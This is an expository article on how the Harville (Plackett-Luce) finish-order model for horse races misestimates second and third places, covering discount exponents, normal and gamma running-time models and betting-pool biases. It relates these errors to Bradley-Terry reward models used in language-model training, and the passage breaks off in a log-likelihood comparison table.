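# What the failures of finish-order probability models imply for reward models trained on rankings

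## The shared formula behind race forecasts and reward models

The Harville model predicts the order of finish in a race from each horse's probability of winning. After each finisher is removed, each remaining horse's chance of coming next is its win probability divided by the sum of the remaining horses' win probabilities. Statisticians call the same rule the Plackett-Luce model and apply it to ranked lists in general. AI developers use it to train reward models, which score a language model's responses so that further training can steer the language model towards high-scoring ones. With only two items, the rule becomes the Bradley-Terry model, the form that reward models most often use.

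Racing researchers have tested the rule for half a century, and race records show that it consistently errs in the same direction for the lower places. Reward models may have the same error, depending on what causes it. The formulas make the causes much easier to follow.

### Win probabilities from a betting pool

North American racetracks sell three basic bets on a single horse. A win bet pays if the horse finishes first, a place bet if it finishes in the first two, and a show bet if it finishes in the first three. An exacta names the first two horses in order, and a trifecta names the first three. The betting is pari-mutuel, which means bettors play against each other, not a bookmaker. The track puts all the win bets into one pool, keeps a percentage (the track take) for taxes, expenses and profit, and divides the rest among those who bet on the winner.

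Suppose bettors put $100,000 into the win pool, $25,000 of it on one horse, and the track keeps 20%. If that horse wins, its backers share $80,000. They get $3.20 for each dollar they bet, so the odds are 2.2 to 1. Given the odds, the horse's share of the pool is (1 − track take) / (1 + odds), which here is 0.8 / 3.2 = 0.25. *Probability and Statistical Models for Racing* (Lo and Bacon-Shone, 2008) gives this formula and treats the share as the bettors' consensus probability that the horse will win. The reasoning is that if a horse's chance were clearly better than its share of the money, it would be a bargain, and bettors would keep backing it until its share rose.

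In many markets bettors put too little on favourites and too much on longshots, a pattern known as the favourite-longshot bias. Lo and Bacon-Shone measured it by raising every bet share to a power and rescaling the results to sum to one. A power of 1 means that the shares are accurate, and a power above 1 means that favourites win more often than their shares imply. Their estimates ranged from 1.10 to 1.16 at five American tracks and came to 1.07 in Japan, but in Hong Kong they were 1.04 at Happy Valley and 0.94 at Sha Tin. At a power of 1.16, a horse with four times as much money on it as another has about five times the other's chance of winning. This bias is a fault in the inputs, separate from any fault in the finish-order formula, and a forecaster can correct it before applying the formula.

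### Harville's rule

To value a place or show bet, a forecaster needs the chances of coming second and third, which the win pool doesn't directly supply. Harville, in *Assigning Probabilities to the Outcomes of Multi-Entry Competitions* (1973, reprinted 2008), introduced an assumption that yields the probability of every finishing order from the win probabilities alone, and applied the results to 335 thoroughbred races. Write p_i for the probability that horse i wins. Then:

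P(i first, j second) = p_i p_j / (1 − p_i)

P(i first, j second, k third) = p_i p_j p_k / [(1 − p_i)(1 − p_i − p_j)]

The first formula multiplies the chance that i wins by j's share of the probability that remains after i is removed. The second repeats the step with both i and j removed. In a race of three horses with win probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the six possible orders have the following probabilities.

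| Order of finish | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.5 | 0.300 |
| A, C, B | 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.200 |
| B, A, C | 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.7 | 0.214 |
| B, C, A | 0.3 × 0.2 / 0.7 | 0.086 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.8 | 0.125 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 × 0.3 / 0.8 | 0.075 |

A's probability of finishing in the first two is 0.839, found by adding the probabilities of the orders in which A is first or second. For C, the longshot, it is 0.486. A bettor who trusted the rule would compare these figures with the money in the place pool and back whichever horse looked underpriced.

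### From ranked responses to a tuned language model

After its first training, a language model can continue text plausibly, but it doesn't necessarily answer well. Developers commonly improve it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has three steps. First, the model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and a rater, either a person or another AI system, picks the best one or ranks them all. Second, developers fit a reward model to these judgements. Third, they tune the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores higher, usually with a KL penalty, a term that lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting distribution. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026), a textbook, covers the fitting and then the tuning.

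The second step uses the racing formula. A rater's judgements are noisy and give only an order, while tuning requires a score for every response, so the developers need an assumption that links scores to orders. For pairs, they usually assume that the chance of one response beating another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). Training then adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual judgements as probable as possible.

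Unlike a race forecaster, who gives each horse its own number, a reward model computes its score from the text of the prompt and the response. It can therefore score responses that no rater has seen, which make up nearly all the responses it scores during tuning.

### Why the formulas are the same

In the Plackett-Luce model each item i has a score s_i, which may be any number, positive or negative. Let w_i = exp(s_i) be the item's weight and W the sum of all the weights. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes the ranking of d items as d − 1 successive choices: a person picks the first item, then the second from those left, and so on. At each stage the chance of picking an item is its weight divided by the total weight still available. The probability of a whole ranking is the product over the stages:

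P(i, then j, then k, ...) = (w_i / W) × (w_j / (W − w_i)) × (w_k / (W − w_i − w_j)) × ...

To get from here to Harville, let the win probability be the chance of being picked at the first stage:

p_i = w_i / W

1 − p_i = (W − w_i) / W

p_j / (1 − p_i) = w_j / (W − w_i), because W cancels

p_i p_j / (1 − p_i) = (w_i / W) × (w_j / (W − w_i))

The left side of the last line is Harville's formula for first and second, and the right side is the first two stages of Plackett-Luce. By the same cancellation, the two formulas also agree for third and all later places. Conversely, the scores s_i = log p_i exactly reproduce any set of positive win probabilities. Adding the same constant to every score multiplies every weight by the same factor and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between scores.

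With two items there is a single stage:

P(i beats j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked it out for chess in the late 1920s, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. For the race above, it gives A a 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 chance of beating B head-to-head.

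The three-horse race gives the same figure. A finishes ahead of B in the orders A-B-C, A-C-B and C-A-B, whose probabilities add up to 0.300 + 0.200 + 0.125 = 0.625. This agreement holds for Plackett-Luce models of any size. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) makes the general point that there is no need to know whether an assessor ranked a small set directly or ranked a larger set from which someone later deleted items. Developers rely on this property, knowingly or not, when they split a ranking of several responses into pairs and fit Bradley-Terry to the pairs.

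The two fields use the formula in opposite directions. Race forecasters start from win probabilities and derive the probabilities of lower finishes, so a wrong formula gives them wrong place and show forecasts. Reward-model developers start from observed rankings and infer scores, so a wrong formula may distort the scores, and those errors can reach the tuned model without anyone seeing a failed forecast.

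### Scores plus noise

The model can also be described without stages. Each competitor's performance is a fixed score plus a random disturbance, and sorting the performances gives the ranking. The distribution of the disturbance determines the ranking model, and one distribution gives Plackett-Luce.

The Plackett-Luce formula is easiest to see with running times. Let the horses' times be independent and exponential, with rate w_i for horse i, so that the chance of horse i still running at time t is exp(−w_i t). The probability density for horse i finishing at time t with every other horse still running is w_i exp(−W t), where W is the sum of all the rates. Integrating this over t gives w_i / W, the Plackett-Luce chance of being first. Exponential times also have no memory: a horse that is still running has the same distribution of time left as it had at the start. So when the winner finishes,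 the race in effect begins again without it, and the chance that j comes next is w_j / (W − w_i). Lo and Bacon-Shone call exponential times "a simple and perhaps unrealistic assumption". It does seem unrealistic, because a real horse's chance of finishing in the next second depends on how far it has run.

Taking minus the logarithm of each running time turns the shortest time into the largest value and preserves the finishing order. The result for horse i is s_i plus a random term whose chance of lying below x is exp(−exp(−x)). This term follows the Gumbel distribution, also known as the double exponential or extreme-value distribution, which is bell-shaped with a longer tail on the high side. Adding independent Gumbel noise to the scores is therefore the same model as drawing independent exponential running times, expressed on a logarithmic scale.

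L. L. Thurstone began the practice of modelling choices as scores plus normal noise in 1927. In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom about choice and showed that it implies choice probabilities of the form w_i / W. Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley found that replacing the normal noise with Gumbel noise makes Thurstone's model equivalent to Luce's axiom. Luce's result concerned single choices. *The Analysis of Permutations* (Plackett, 1975) defined probability distributions over whole orderings and applied them to election data, among other things. *Permutation Probabilities as Models for Horse Races* (Henery, 1981, reprinted 2008) then applied the simplest of Plackett's models to horse racing, alongside a model with normal noise.

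Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that for choices among three or more options, only Gumbel noise produces Luce's choice probabilities, provided the noise terms are independent and share one distribution. He also derived the Gumbel from a weaker premise than Luce's. If someone is offered either a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, or ten identical servings of each, it seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should be the same in both cases. Among models with independent noise for every serving, only the Gumbel guarantees this, because the best of ten Gumbel draws is again a Gumbel draw, shifted up by log 10, and all three drinks shift by the same amount. The guarantee holds only when every option is multiplied equally, so it does not cover a choice between ten coffees and one tea,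 which is the kind of case that near-duplicate responses create.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Luce's axiom is usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. It requires that the odds between two options not depend on which other options are available. In the example race, the odds of A winning rather than B are 0.5 to 0.3, or 5 to 3. If C withdraws, under IIA A's chance rises to 0.625 and B's to 0.375. If instead a strong new horse D enters and takes half the total probability, A's chance falls to 0.25 and B's to 0.15. The odds between A and B remain 5 to 3 in both cases. IIA would fail if C withdrew and its whole 0.2 went to B, leaving A and B level. That might happen if B and C were both front-runners that hurt each other's chances.

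In *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2021), Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues state Luce's theorem that, if every option has some chance of being chosen over every other, IIA holds exactly when choice probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of fixed scores. IIA does not cover second or third place. To get a ranking, one must also assume that each later place is filled as if by a fresh choice from the remaining options. Under that assumption, any choice model that satisfies IIA produces a Plackett-Luce ranking, as *Choosing to Rank* (2018) notes.

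Voting theory has a different condition, also called IIA, which comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow and applies to rules that combine many people's rankings into one. The options stay fixed and the voters' rankings vary. If no voter changes their order of x and y between two situations, the combined ranking must order x and y the same way in both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* illustrates this with three voters whose rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB in one case and BAC, CAB and BCA in another. Each voter ranks A and C in the same order in both cases. Majority voting between the two puts C ahead both times. A points system that gives two for a first place and one for a second ties A with C in the first case and puts C ahead in the second, so it breaks Arrow's condition. Arrow's condition doesn't involve probabilities. Luce called his axiom a probabilistic version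 of Arrow's principle, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proved a precise connection, but the principle they used concerns one person choosing from larger and smaller menus, not the merging of votes. From here on, IIA without qualification means Luce's condition.

IIA is also easy to confuse with statistical independence of the noise, which means that one competitor's luck carries no information about another's, but neither property implies the other. Suppose three horses have independent normal noise of equal spread, with A one standard deviation ahead of B and C, who are level. In a match A beats B with probability 0.760, odds of 3.17 to 1. In the three-horse race A wins with probability 0.634 and B with 0.183, odds of 3.46 to 1. IIA fails here, even though the noise is independent, because normal noise has the wrong shape. IIA can also hold when the noise is not independent. If every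 competitor has Gumbel noise plus the same shared disturbance, such as a muddy track that slows all the horses equally, their performances are correlated, but the shared part cancels from every comparison, as Yellott points out. A failure of IIA can therefore come from the shape of the noise or from luck that some competitors share and others don't, and these two causes need different repairs.

Pairwise data cannot test IIA directly, because IIA compares the odds between A and B in one set of options with their odds in another, and in pairwise data A and B appear together only in the set {A, B}. Pairwise data can test a consequence of the Bradley-Terry form, which is that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at 5 to 3 and B beats C at 3 to 2, then A must beat C at 5 to 2. Hamilton and colleagues trace this rule to a 1955 paper by I. J. Good. Data that violate the rule, such as a rock-paper-scissors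 cycle, refute Bradley-Terry and therefore IIA for any larger set. Data that satisfy it do not establish IIA, because Yellott showed that other noise distributions match Bradley-Terry perfectly on pairs and differ from it only on triples.

Pairwise comparisons make it hard to distinguish even the normal model from Bradley-Terry. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 76.0% each, the normal model gives A a 92.1% chance of beating C, and Bradley-Terry gives 91.0%. Telling the two models apart with any confidence would take a few thousand comparisons of A and C, but preference datasets seldom compare the same two responses more than a handful of times. Race records contain information that these pairs lack, namely a win probability for every horse in the full field and the finishing order of the horses behind the winner.

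## How far the formula misses second and third places

Researchers test the Harville model by comparing its predictions with race results. They take each horse's win probability from the betting, use the model to compute its chance of coming second, and group the horses by that chance. If the model is right, about 30% of the horses with a predicted chance of 30% should come second. The same comparison works for third place, and for finishing in the first two or the first three.

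### Predicted and actual finishes

Harville compared predicted and actual finishes in 335 races, and *The Racetrack* (Kreel, 1993), a thesis that reviews the betting literature, reports the results. Horses with a high predicted chance of coming second did so less often than predicted, and horses with a low predicted chance did so more often. Third place showed the same pattern. But the predictions for finishing in the first two were very close to the actual frequencies. Harville attributed this to two errors that roughly cancelled, because bettors underrated favourites' chances of winning and the formula overrated their chances of coming second. For longshots, both errors went the other way.

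A small 1990 test by Stern, which Kreel reproduces, gives the counts for second place in 47 races with six runners each. Stern took the win probabilities from the starting odds.

| Predicted chance of second | Horses | Expected seconds | Actual seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | 66 | 4.2 | 6 |
| 0.10–0.15 | 61 | 7.7 | 7 |
| 0.15–0.20 | 49 | 8.6 | 13 |
| 0.20–0.25 | 55 | 12.5 | 12 |
| Above 0.25 | 51 | 14.1 | 9 |

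Of the 51 horses with the best predicted chances, nine came second, against an expected 14. Horses with a predicted chance below 0.20 came second 26 times, against an expected 20. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the bottom row about one time in ten, so the table proves little by itself, but larger samples show gaps in the same direction.

In *Efficiency of the Market for Racetrack Betting*, Hausch, Ziemba and Rubinstein (1981) compared predicted with actual place and show frequencies, using five times as many races as Harville. Their sample included 1,065 races from the 1978 season at Exhibition Park in Vancouver and 627 from the 1973–74 season at Santa Anita in California, with almost 15,000 runners in all. According to Kreel, the differences were statistically significant in twelve of the probability groups. So Harville's close match for the first two places did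 not fully hold in a larger sample.

*Probability models on horse-race outcomes* (Ali, 1998) reports the biggest test, with more than 15,000 races. Ali estimated each model from the horses' shares of the win pool, and included models with normal or gamma running times. Every model overestimated the chance of finishing second or third for horses likely to do so, and underestimated it for horses unlikely to do so. In a small example from Stern's races, a gamma model predicted 11.2 second-place finishes among the 42 horses to which it gave the best chances, but only eight of them finished second. Harville's formula was less accurate still. Changing the shape of the noise therefore seems to remove only some of the error.

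### The error in a four-horse race

Suppose four horses have win probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. Under the Harville model, the favourite's chance of finishing in the first two is its chance of winning plus its chance of coming second behind each of the other three:

0.50 + (0.25 × 0.50/0.75) + (0.15 × 0.50/0.85) + (0.10 × 0.50/0.90) = 0.81

The same calculation for the longshot gives:

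0.10 + (0.50 × 0.10/0.50) + (0.25 × 0.10/0.75) + (0.15 × 0.10/0.85) = 0.25

Forecasters can correct for the pattern in the race records by raising the win probabilities to a power below one, called a discount exponent, before calculating each horse's chance of coming second. Lo and Bacon-Shone (1992) proposed this method in *An Approximation to Ordering Probabilities of Multi-Entry Competitions* as a shortcut to the normal and gamma models. They obtained an exponent of about 0.67 when they approximated the normal model for four-horse races in Hong Kong. Raising the four win probabilities to the power 0.67 gives weights of 0.629, 0.395, 0.281 and 0.214. The favourite had five times the longshot's chance of winning, but only 2.9 times the longshot's weight in the contest for second.

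The chances of winning stay as they were. The favourite's chance of finishing in the first two becomes:

0.50 + (0.25 × 0.629/1.123) + (0.15 × 0.629/1.237) + (0.10 × 0.629/1.304) = 0.76

Each denominator is the sum of the weights of the three horses still in contention. For the longshot:

0.10 + (0.50 × 0.214/0.889) + (0.25 × 0.214/1.123) + (0.15 × 0.214/1.237) = 0.29

| Win probability | Second, Harville | Second, discounted | First two, Harville | First two, discounted |
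|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.310 | 0.264 | 0.810 | 0.764 |
| 0.25 | 0.322 | 0.300 | 0.572 | 0.550 |
| 0.15 | 0.217 | 0.242 | 0.367 | 0.392 |
| 0.10 | 0.151 | 0.194 | 0.251 | 0.294 |

If the discounted figures are right, Harville's formula is off by less than five percentage points for every horse, but the longshot's chance of coming second is still 28% higher than the formula predicts. The error can also make a losing bet on the favourite look profitable. If the place pool pays $1.25 for each dollar on the favourite, a bettor who uses Harville's formula expects to get back about $1.01 per dollar but will actually get back about 96 cents on average.

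### Wrong formulas, mispriced pools and biased odds

Place forecasts can differ from race results for three reasons, which researchers have not always distinguished. The formula may be wrong, so that even accurate win probabilities lead to inaccurate place probabilities. Bettors may misprice the place or show pool by betting too little on some horses relative to their actual chances of placing. Or the win probabilities may be biased before anyone applies the formula. Reward-model training has no betting pools, so the first reason is the one that matters there.

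Profits from place and show betting are evidence about the pools. The best-known system for such betting was built by Hausch and colleagues on Harville's formula. Ziemba (2019), in *Dr. Z's place & show racetrack betting system*, explains that it uses data from a simple market, the win pool, to work out fair prices in the more complicated ones. The bettor computes each horse's chance of placing or showing from the win-pool shares and multiplies it by what the place or show pool would pay per dollar. If the result is far enough above 1, the bettor bets the amount that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which in theory makes wealth grow fastest in the long run.

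Kreel reproduces the returns to one-dollar bets at the two tracks, where a combined 1,247 place and show bets had a predicted return of at least 1.04. These bets made a profit of 2.6%, less than the 4% predicted for even the weakest of them. The 236 bets with a predicted return of at least 1.16 made 19.5%. Bets with higher predicted returns did earn more, so the system was finding real bargains, but its predictions were not accurate enough to exploit the small ones. Harville had earlier found that betting whenever the predicted return exceeded 1 did not make money.

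Hausch and Ziemba (1985), in *Transactions Costs, Extent of Inefficiencies, Entries and Multiple Wagers*, extended the system to almost any track and any starting wealth. Kreel reports that across 2,192 races, their system made 531 bets, won 312 and returned 11.4% on the money staked. These figures somewhat overstate the system's performance, because more than two thirds of the bets came from the same two seasons that the 1981 paper studied, and 19 bets on three Kentucky Derby days supplied 30% of the profit. Stein and Mizzi (1991), in *Estimation of the degree of market inefficiency in place and show betting*, describe the finding more modestly, as occasional bets with a positive expected profit.

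The betting system can be profitable even when Harville's formula is wrong, because its high cut-off leaves a margin for error. Suppose the place pool in the four-horse race would pay $1.50 per dollar on the favourite. With Harville's probability of 0.81, the predicted return is 1.22, which passes the cut-off of 1.20 used at Exhibition Park. With the discounted probability of 0.76, the return is 1.15, which is lower than the bettor thinks but still an expected profit of 15 cents per dollar. Lo, Bacon-Shone and Busche note in *The Application of Ranking Probability Models to Racetrack Betting* (1995) that the system relies on the formula's assumption of exponential running times, although other distributions had fitted the race data better.

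The opposite mistake is to blame bettors for an error in the formula. Kreel describes a study by Asch and colleagues of the exacta pools for 510 American races in 1984. They used Harville's formula to calculate from the win pool how bettors should spread their exacta money. The actual exacta pool didn't match, and they concluded that bettors were inconsistent. They also found that winning exactas paid less than the win odds implied, while losing ones showed no such shortfall. They took this as a sign that insiders were betting in the exacta pool, where they would be harder to spot. But a biased formula could have produced both results. If exacta bettors predict second place better than Harville's formula does, their money will not match the formula, and the orders they favour will win more often than it predicts and pay less. Insiders may well have been betting too, but a comparison that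 assumes Harville's formula cannot show it.

### How biased odds hide the error

Most of these tests take win probabilities directly from the betting, so the favourite-longshot bias affects their results. Lo and Bacon-Shone estimated this bias at nine tracks or groups of tracks, expressing it as a power that equals 1 when the betting is accurate.

| Track | Races | Estimated power | p-value against a power of 1 | Average win pool |
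|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saratoga, 1970–74 | 9,072 | 1.16 | near 0 | $25,000 |
| Roosevelt, 1970–74 | 5,806 | 1.13 | near 0 | $218,000 |
| Yonkers, 1970–74 | 5,369 | 1.13 | near 0 | $228,000 |
| Meadowlands, 1983–84 | 705 | 1.12 | 0.02 | $52,000 |
| Atlantic City, 1983–84 | 712 | 1.10 | 0.08 | unknown |
| Japan, 1990 | 1,607 | 1.07 | 0.01 | $168,000 |
| Happy Valley, Hong Kong, 1981–89 | 2,212 | 1.04 | 0.25 | $1.1 million |
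| Shanghai, 1923–35 | 730 | 1.03 | 0.38 | unknown |
| Sha Tin, Hong Kong, 1981–89 | 1,943 | 0.94 | 0.04 | $1.1 million |

The bias is clear in the three largest American samples. The reversal at Sha Tin is less certain, because one p-value of 0.04 among nine tests would not be surprising by chance. Lo and Bacon-Shone suggest that Hong Kong's enormous pools attract more careful research, which makes the odds more accurate. *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems* (Benter, 2008; first published in 1994) supports the idea that bettors there were doing serious research. Benter belonged to a Hong Kong betting syndicate and describes how to combine a statistical model of the horses with the public's odds. But pool size can't fully explain the differences in bias. Roosevelt's pools were nearly nine times as large as Saratoga's, yet its bias was almost as strong, and Japan had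 about half Roosevelt's bias despite having smaller pools.

Economists disagree about why the bias exists. *The Favorite Longshot Midas* (2018) lists the two standard explanations, unusual preferences and mistaken beliefs among bettors. It proposes a third, in which tracks mislead uninformed bettors and profit from taxing the better-informed ones who bet against them. Whatever the cause, only the size and direction of the bias affect a place forecast.

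The four-horse race shows how the bias interacts with the formula. Let 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 now be the horses' shares of the win pool, which may or may not equal their true chances of winning. Assume also that the discount exponent of 0.67 correctly describes the contest for second. The favourite's true chances then depend on the track's bias:

| | Favourite wins | Favourite second | Favourite in first two |
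|---|---|---|---|
| Harville forecast from the pool shares | 0.500 | 0.310 | 0.810 |
| True chances, no bias (power 1) | 0.500 | 0.264 | 0.764 |
| True chances, Saratoga's bias (power 1.16) | 0.541 | 0.258 | 0.799 |
| True chances, Sha Tin's bias (power 0.94) | 0.485 | 0.266 | 0.751 |

With Saratoga's bias, the forecast for second place is 0.052 too high, but the odds understate the favourite's chance of winning by 0.041, so the forecast for the first two is only 0.011 too high. Harville found the same pattern in the 335 races, with clear errors for second place and almost none for the first two. With Sha Tin's bias, the two errors add up instead, and the forecast for the first two is 0.059 too high. The formula would therefore look much better at Saratoga than at Sha Tin, even if horses came second in the same way at both tracks.

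Correcting only one of the errors can make a forecast worse. At Saratoga, applying Harville's formula to the uncorrected pool shares gives the favourite a 0.810 chance of finishing in the first two, against a true chance of 0.799. If a forecaster first adjusts the pool shares to the true win probabilities, the formula gives 0.846. The betting system of Hausch and colleagues used uncorrected pool shares, and Kreel notes that nearly all the bets in the 1985 results were on favoured horses that the public had underbet to place or show. Those are the horses for which the two errors cancel. The system may have worked partly because of this, which would make its profits even weaker evidence for the formula than they first appear.

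Ali's result is harder to explain by the betting bias. Where the bias exists, longshots' shares of the win pool are too high, so forecasts based on those shares should overestimate longshots' chances of coming second or third, but Ali found that the models underestimated them. If the races had the usual American bias, the models' true error for longshots must be larger than Ali measured.

The cleanest tests correct the win probabilities first. In 1981, Tuckwell did this for 3,849 runners in 286 Australian races, fitting a curve that converts bookmakers' odds into win probabilities before applying Harville's formula. Kreel reports that only two of the ten probability groups showed a significant difference between the predicted and actual frequencies of placing, which in Australia means finishing in the first three. Horses with a predicted chance of 0.05 to 0.08 placed more often than predicted,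 and those with a predicted chance of 0.6 to 0.8 placed less often. Both differences are in the direction of Harville's second-place error, and biased odds are an unlikely cause because the win probabilities had been corrected. Kreel adds that the first group could be backed for a long-term profit, but that is true only if the place odds on those horses were too generous, which a wrong prediction from Harville's formula doesn't establish.

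Deza, Huang and Metel (2017) measured the error more precisely in *Managing losses in exotic horse race wagering*. They fitted their model to the first 70% of 1,168 races from the 2013–14 season at Flamboro Downs, a harness track in Ontario. They first estimated each horse's chance of winning from the odds and two handicapping ratings, then found the exponents that best predicted who came second, third and fourth. Harville's formula corresponds to an exponent of 1 at every stage, but the fitted values were 0.60 for second, 0.38 for third and 0.26 for fourth. Their p-values are for tests against 0, not 1, but the standard errors they imply put even the second-place exponent more than five standard errors below 1. An exponent of 0.60 is also below the value of about 0.75 that Lo and Bacon-Shone's approximation to the normal model gives for fields of eight or nine horses, which agrees with Ali's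 finding that the normal model also makes likely placers look too strong.

The exponents fall quickly from one stage to the next, and by fourth place the win probabilities are a much weaker guide to which of the remaining horses will finish ahead. If one horse is four times as likely to win as another, Harville's formula keeps the odds between them at 4 to 1 for every later place. At Flamboro Downs, the fitted odds are 2.3 to 1 for second, 1.7 to 1 for third and 1.4 to 1 for fourth.

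The same data also separate the formula's error from the bettors'. Deza and colleagues fitted exponents to the money in the superfecta pool, where bettors must name the first four horses in order, and got 0.82 for second, 0.53 for third and 0.41 for fourth. These apply to the raw odds, and on roughly the same scale the exponents for the actual finishes are 0.65, 0.42 and 0.28. So the bettors already treated the lower places as less predictable than Harville's formula implies, but still as more predictable than they turned out to be.

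## Why the formula fails and how race forecasters correct it

Harville's formula is exact when running times are independent and exponential. Exponential times are memoryless, so the odds between the remaining horses are the same when the winner finishes as they were at the start. With more realistic running times, those odds have moved closer to even by then. Raising the win probabilities to a discount exponent below one approximates this shift.

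### Why the odds shift before second place

If finishing times are exponential and one horse has twice another's rate, it is twice as likely to finish in the next instant at every moment when both are still running. Henery's 1981 model uses normal times instead, with the same spread for every horse and a lower mean for better ones. If horse A's mean time is one standard deviation shorter than horse B's and both are still running, A is 5.2 times as likely as B to finish in the next instant at one standard deviation before A's mean time, 2.8 times as likely at A's mean time, and 1.9 times as likely at B's mean time. The ratio falls because a good horse that is still running late in the race is running worse than usual, so its general ability is a weaker guide to when it will finish.

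The three-horse race from the first section, in which A is one standard deviation ahead of B and C, gives the effect on second place. A wins with probability 0.634 and each of the others with probability 0.183. Suppose B wins. Harville's formula keeps A's odds against C at 3.46 to 1 and gives A a 0.776 chance of coming second. Under the normal model, A comes second behind B if it beats C but not B. The chance of that is the chance of beating C minus the chance of beating both:

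0.7602 − 0.6337 = 0.1265

Dividing the chance that B wins and A comes second by B's 0.183 chance of winning gives A a 0.691 chance of coming second if B wins, or odds of only 2.24 to 1. A's overall chance of coming second is 0.253, but Harville's formula gives 0.284.

Stern's 1990 gamma model has a more intuitive mechanism. Each horse collects points at random moments, at its own constant average rate, and finishes when it has r points. With r = 1, the times are exponential and the model is Harville's. With r = 2, suppose A collects points twice as fast as B. Both horses need two points at the start, so A is four times as likely to finish in the first few instants. Later, a horse that is still running probably has one point already and needs only one more, so A's advantage falls towards two to one. As r grows, the model approaches Henery's. Lo and Bacon-Shone (1992) call it an open question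 whether this mechanism is reasonable for horses. The model is useful either way, because raising r moves the shape of the noise smoothly from exponential towards normal.

Baker (2019), in *New order-statistics-based ranking models and faster computation of outcome probabilities*, connects the noise shape to how competitors behave. Good competitors sometimes perform badly, and some horses often win but finish far behind when they are not near the front. Forecasts depend only on the order of finish, so stretching the time scale doesn't change them. If we stretch it until gamma times resemble exponential times among the fastest finishers, the gamma model has a longer tail of slow times than the exponential model. Strong horses therefore fail badly more often under the gamma model than under Harville's formula. We can't tell from finishing orders alone why such horses fail. The horse may be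 unwell, or its rider may stop pushing once the race is lost.

### Fitting the mean times, then integrating

A forecaster who wants to use normal or gamma times has no direct record of each horse's mean time, and has to work it out from the betting. In their 2008 paper, Lo and Bacon-Shone describe the usual procedure. Let θ_i stand for horse i's mean time, f for the probability density of a running time and F for the chance that the time is shorter than t. The first step is to write each horse's chance of winning in terms of the mean times:

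p_i = ∫ f(t | θ_i) × ∏_{r≠i} [1 − F(t | θ_r)] dt

The integral adds up, over all times t, the chances that horse i finishes at t and every other horse takes longer. Each horse has one such equation. The forecaster takes the win probabilities from the betting and solves the equations together for the mean times. Only the differences between the means affect the order, so the forecaster can set one mean to zero.

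The last step uses these means to find the chance of each finishing order. For the first two places it is:

P(i first, j second) = ∫ F(t | θ_i) × f(t | θ_j) × ∏_{r≠i,j} [1 − F(t | θ_r)] dt

Here j finishes at time t, i has already finished, and the others are still running. With exponential times, the two integrals reduce to Harville's formula. With normal times, the integrals have no simple solution, so a computer must solve a set of nonlinear equations for every race and then evaluate an integral for every order of interest. A race with 14 horses has 2,184 possible trifectas, and a bettor must price them in the last few minutes before the start, when the odds are close to final.

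The probability of a complete ranking is even harder to compute when there are many competitors. If 50 competitors are equally good, any particular ranking has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁵, which is too small to estimate by simulating random races. Baker found a faster method that uses the nested structure of the integral. It starts with the last finisher and works forward to the winner, storing a running total at each point on a grid of times. On a desktop computer, this takes 1.4 milliseconds for a ranking of 20 competitors and 157 milliseconds for 80.

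### The discount model

The discount exponents that Lo and Bacon-Shone proposed in 1992 avoid these integrals. With an exponent of λ for second place and a lower one, τ, for third, the formula becomes:

P(i first, j second, k third) = p_i × (p_j^λ / Σ_{s≠i} p_s^λ) × (p_k^τ / Σ_{t≠i,j} p_t^τ)

They set λ to 0.76 and τ to 0.62. A horse four times as likely to win as another is then 2.9 times as likely to come second if a third horse wins, and 2.4 times as likely to come third if two other horses take the first two places.

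The exponents come mainly from the normal distribution and only slightly from race results. Lo and Bacon-Shone calculated second-place probabilities under the normal model for real races. For pairs of horses behind the winner, they then found which power of the win odds gives the odds for second. The power was nearly the same each time, averaging 0.767 in Hong Kong, 0.756 at the Meadowlands in New Jersey and 0.779 in Japan, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.03. For third place, the averages were between 0.64 and 0.66. Lo and Bacon-Shone used 0.62, which they got by comparing two models fitted to the results, but 0.65 fits about equally well.

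The exponents rise with the number of runners, as the Hong Kong races show.

| Runners | Exponent for second | Exponent for third |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| 14 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

In Japanese races with 18 runners, the exponents reach 0.80 and 0.69. The rise makes sense because the first two horses tend to finish closer together in a large field, which leaves less time for the odds to shift between the two finishes. The spread of ability matters less than field size. In simulated ten-horse races, the exponent for second fell only from 0.77 to 0.73 as the field went from closely matched to very uneven.

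The discount model approximates the normal model well. If the normal model were true, a forecaster who used the discount model for the first two places at the Meadowlands would lose an average of 0.0003 per race in the log probability assigned to the actual result. With Harville's formula, the average loss would be 0.0200, about 60 times as large.

### Which model fits the results best

Lo and Bacon-Shone compared the models on real races by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that each model assigned to the actual results. This total, the log-likelihood, is negative, and a total closer to zero means a better fit. All the models use the same win probabilities from the win pool, so any difference in fit comes from the lower places.

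| Bet and track | Races | Harville | Normal (Henery) | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta, Meadowlands | 510 | −1875.77 | −1859.63 | −1859.25 |
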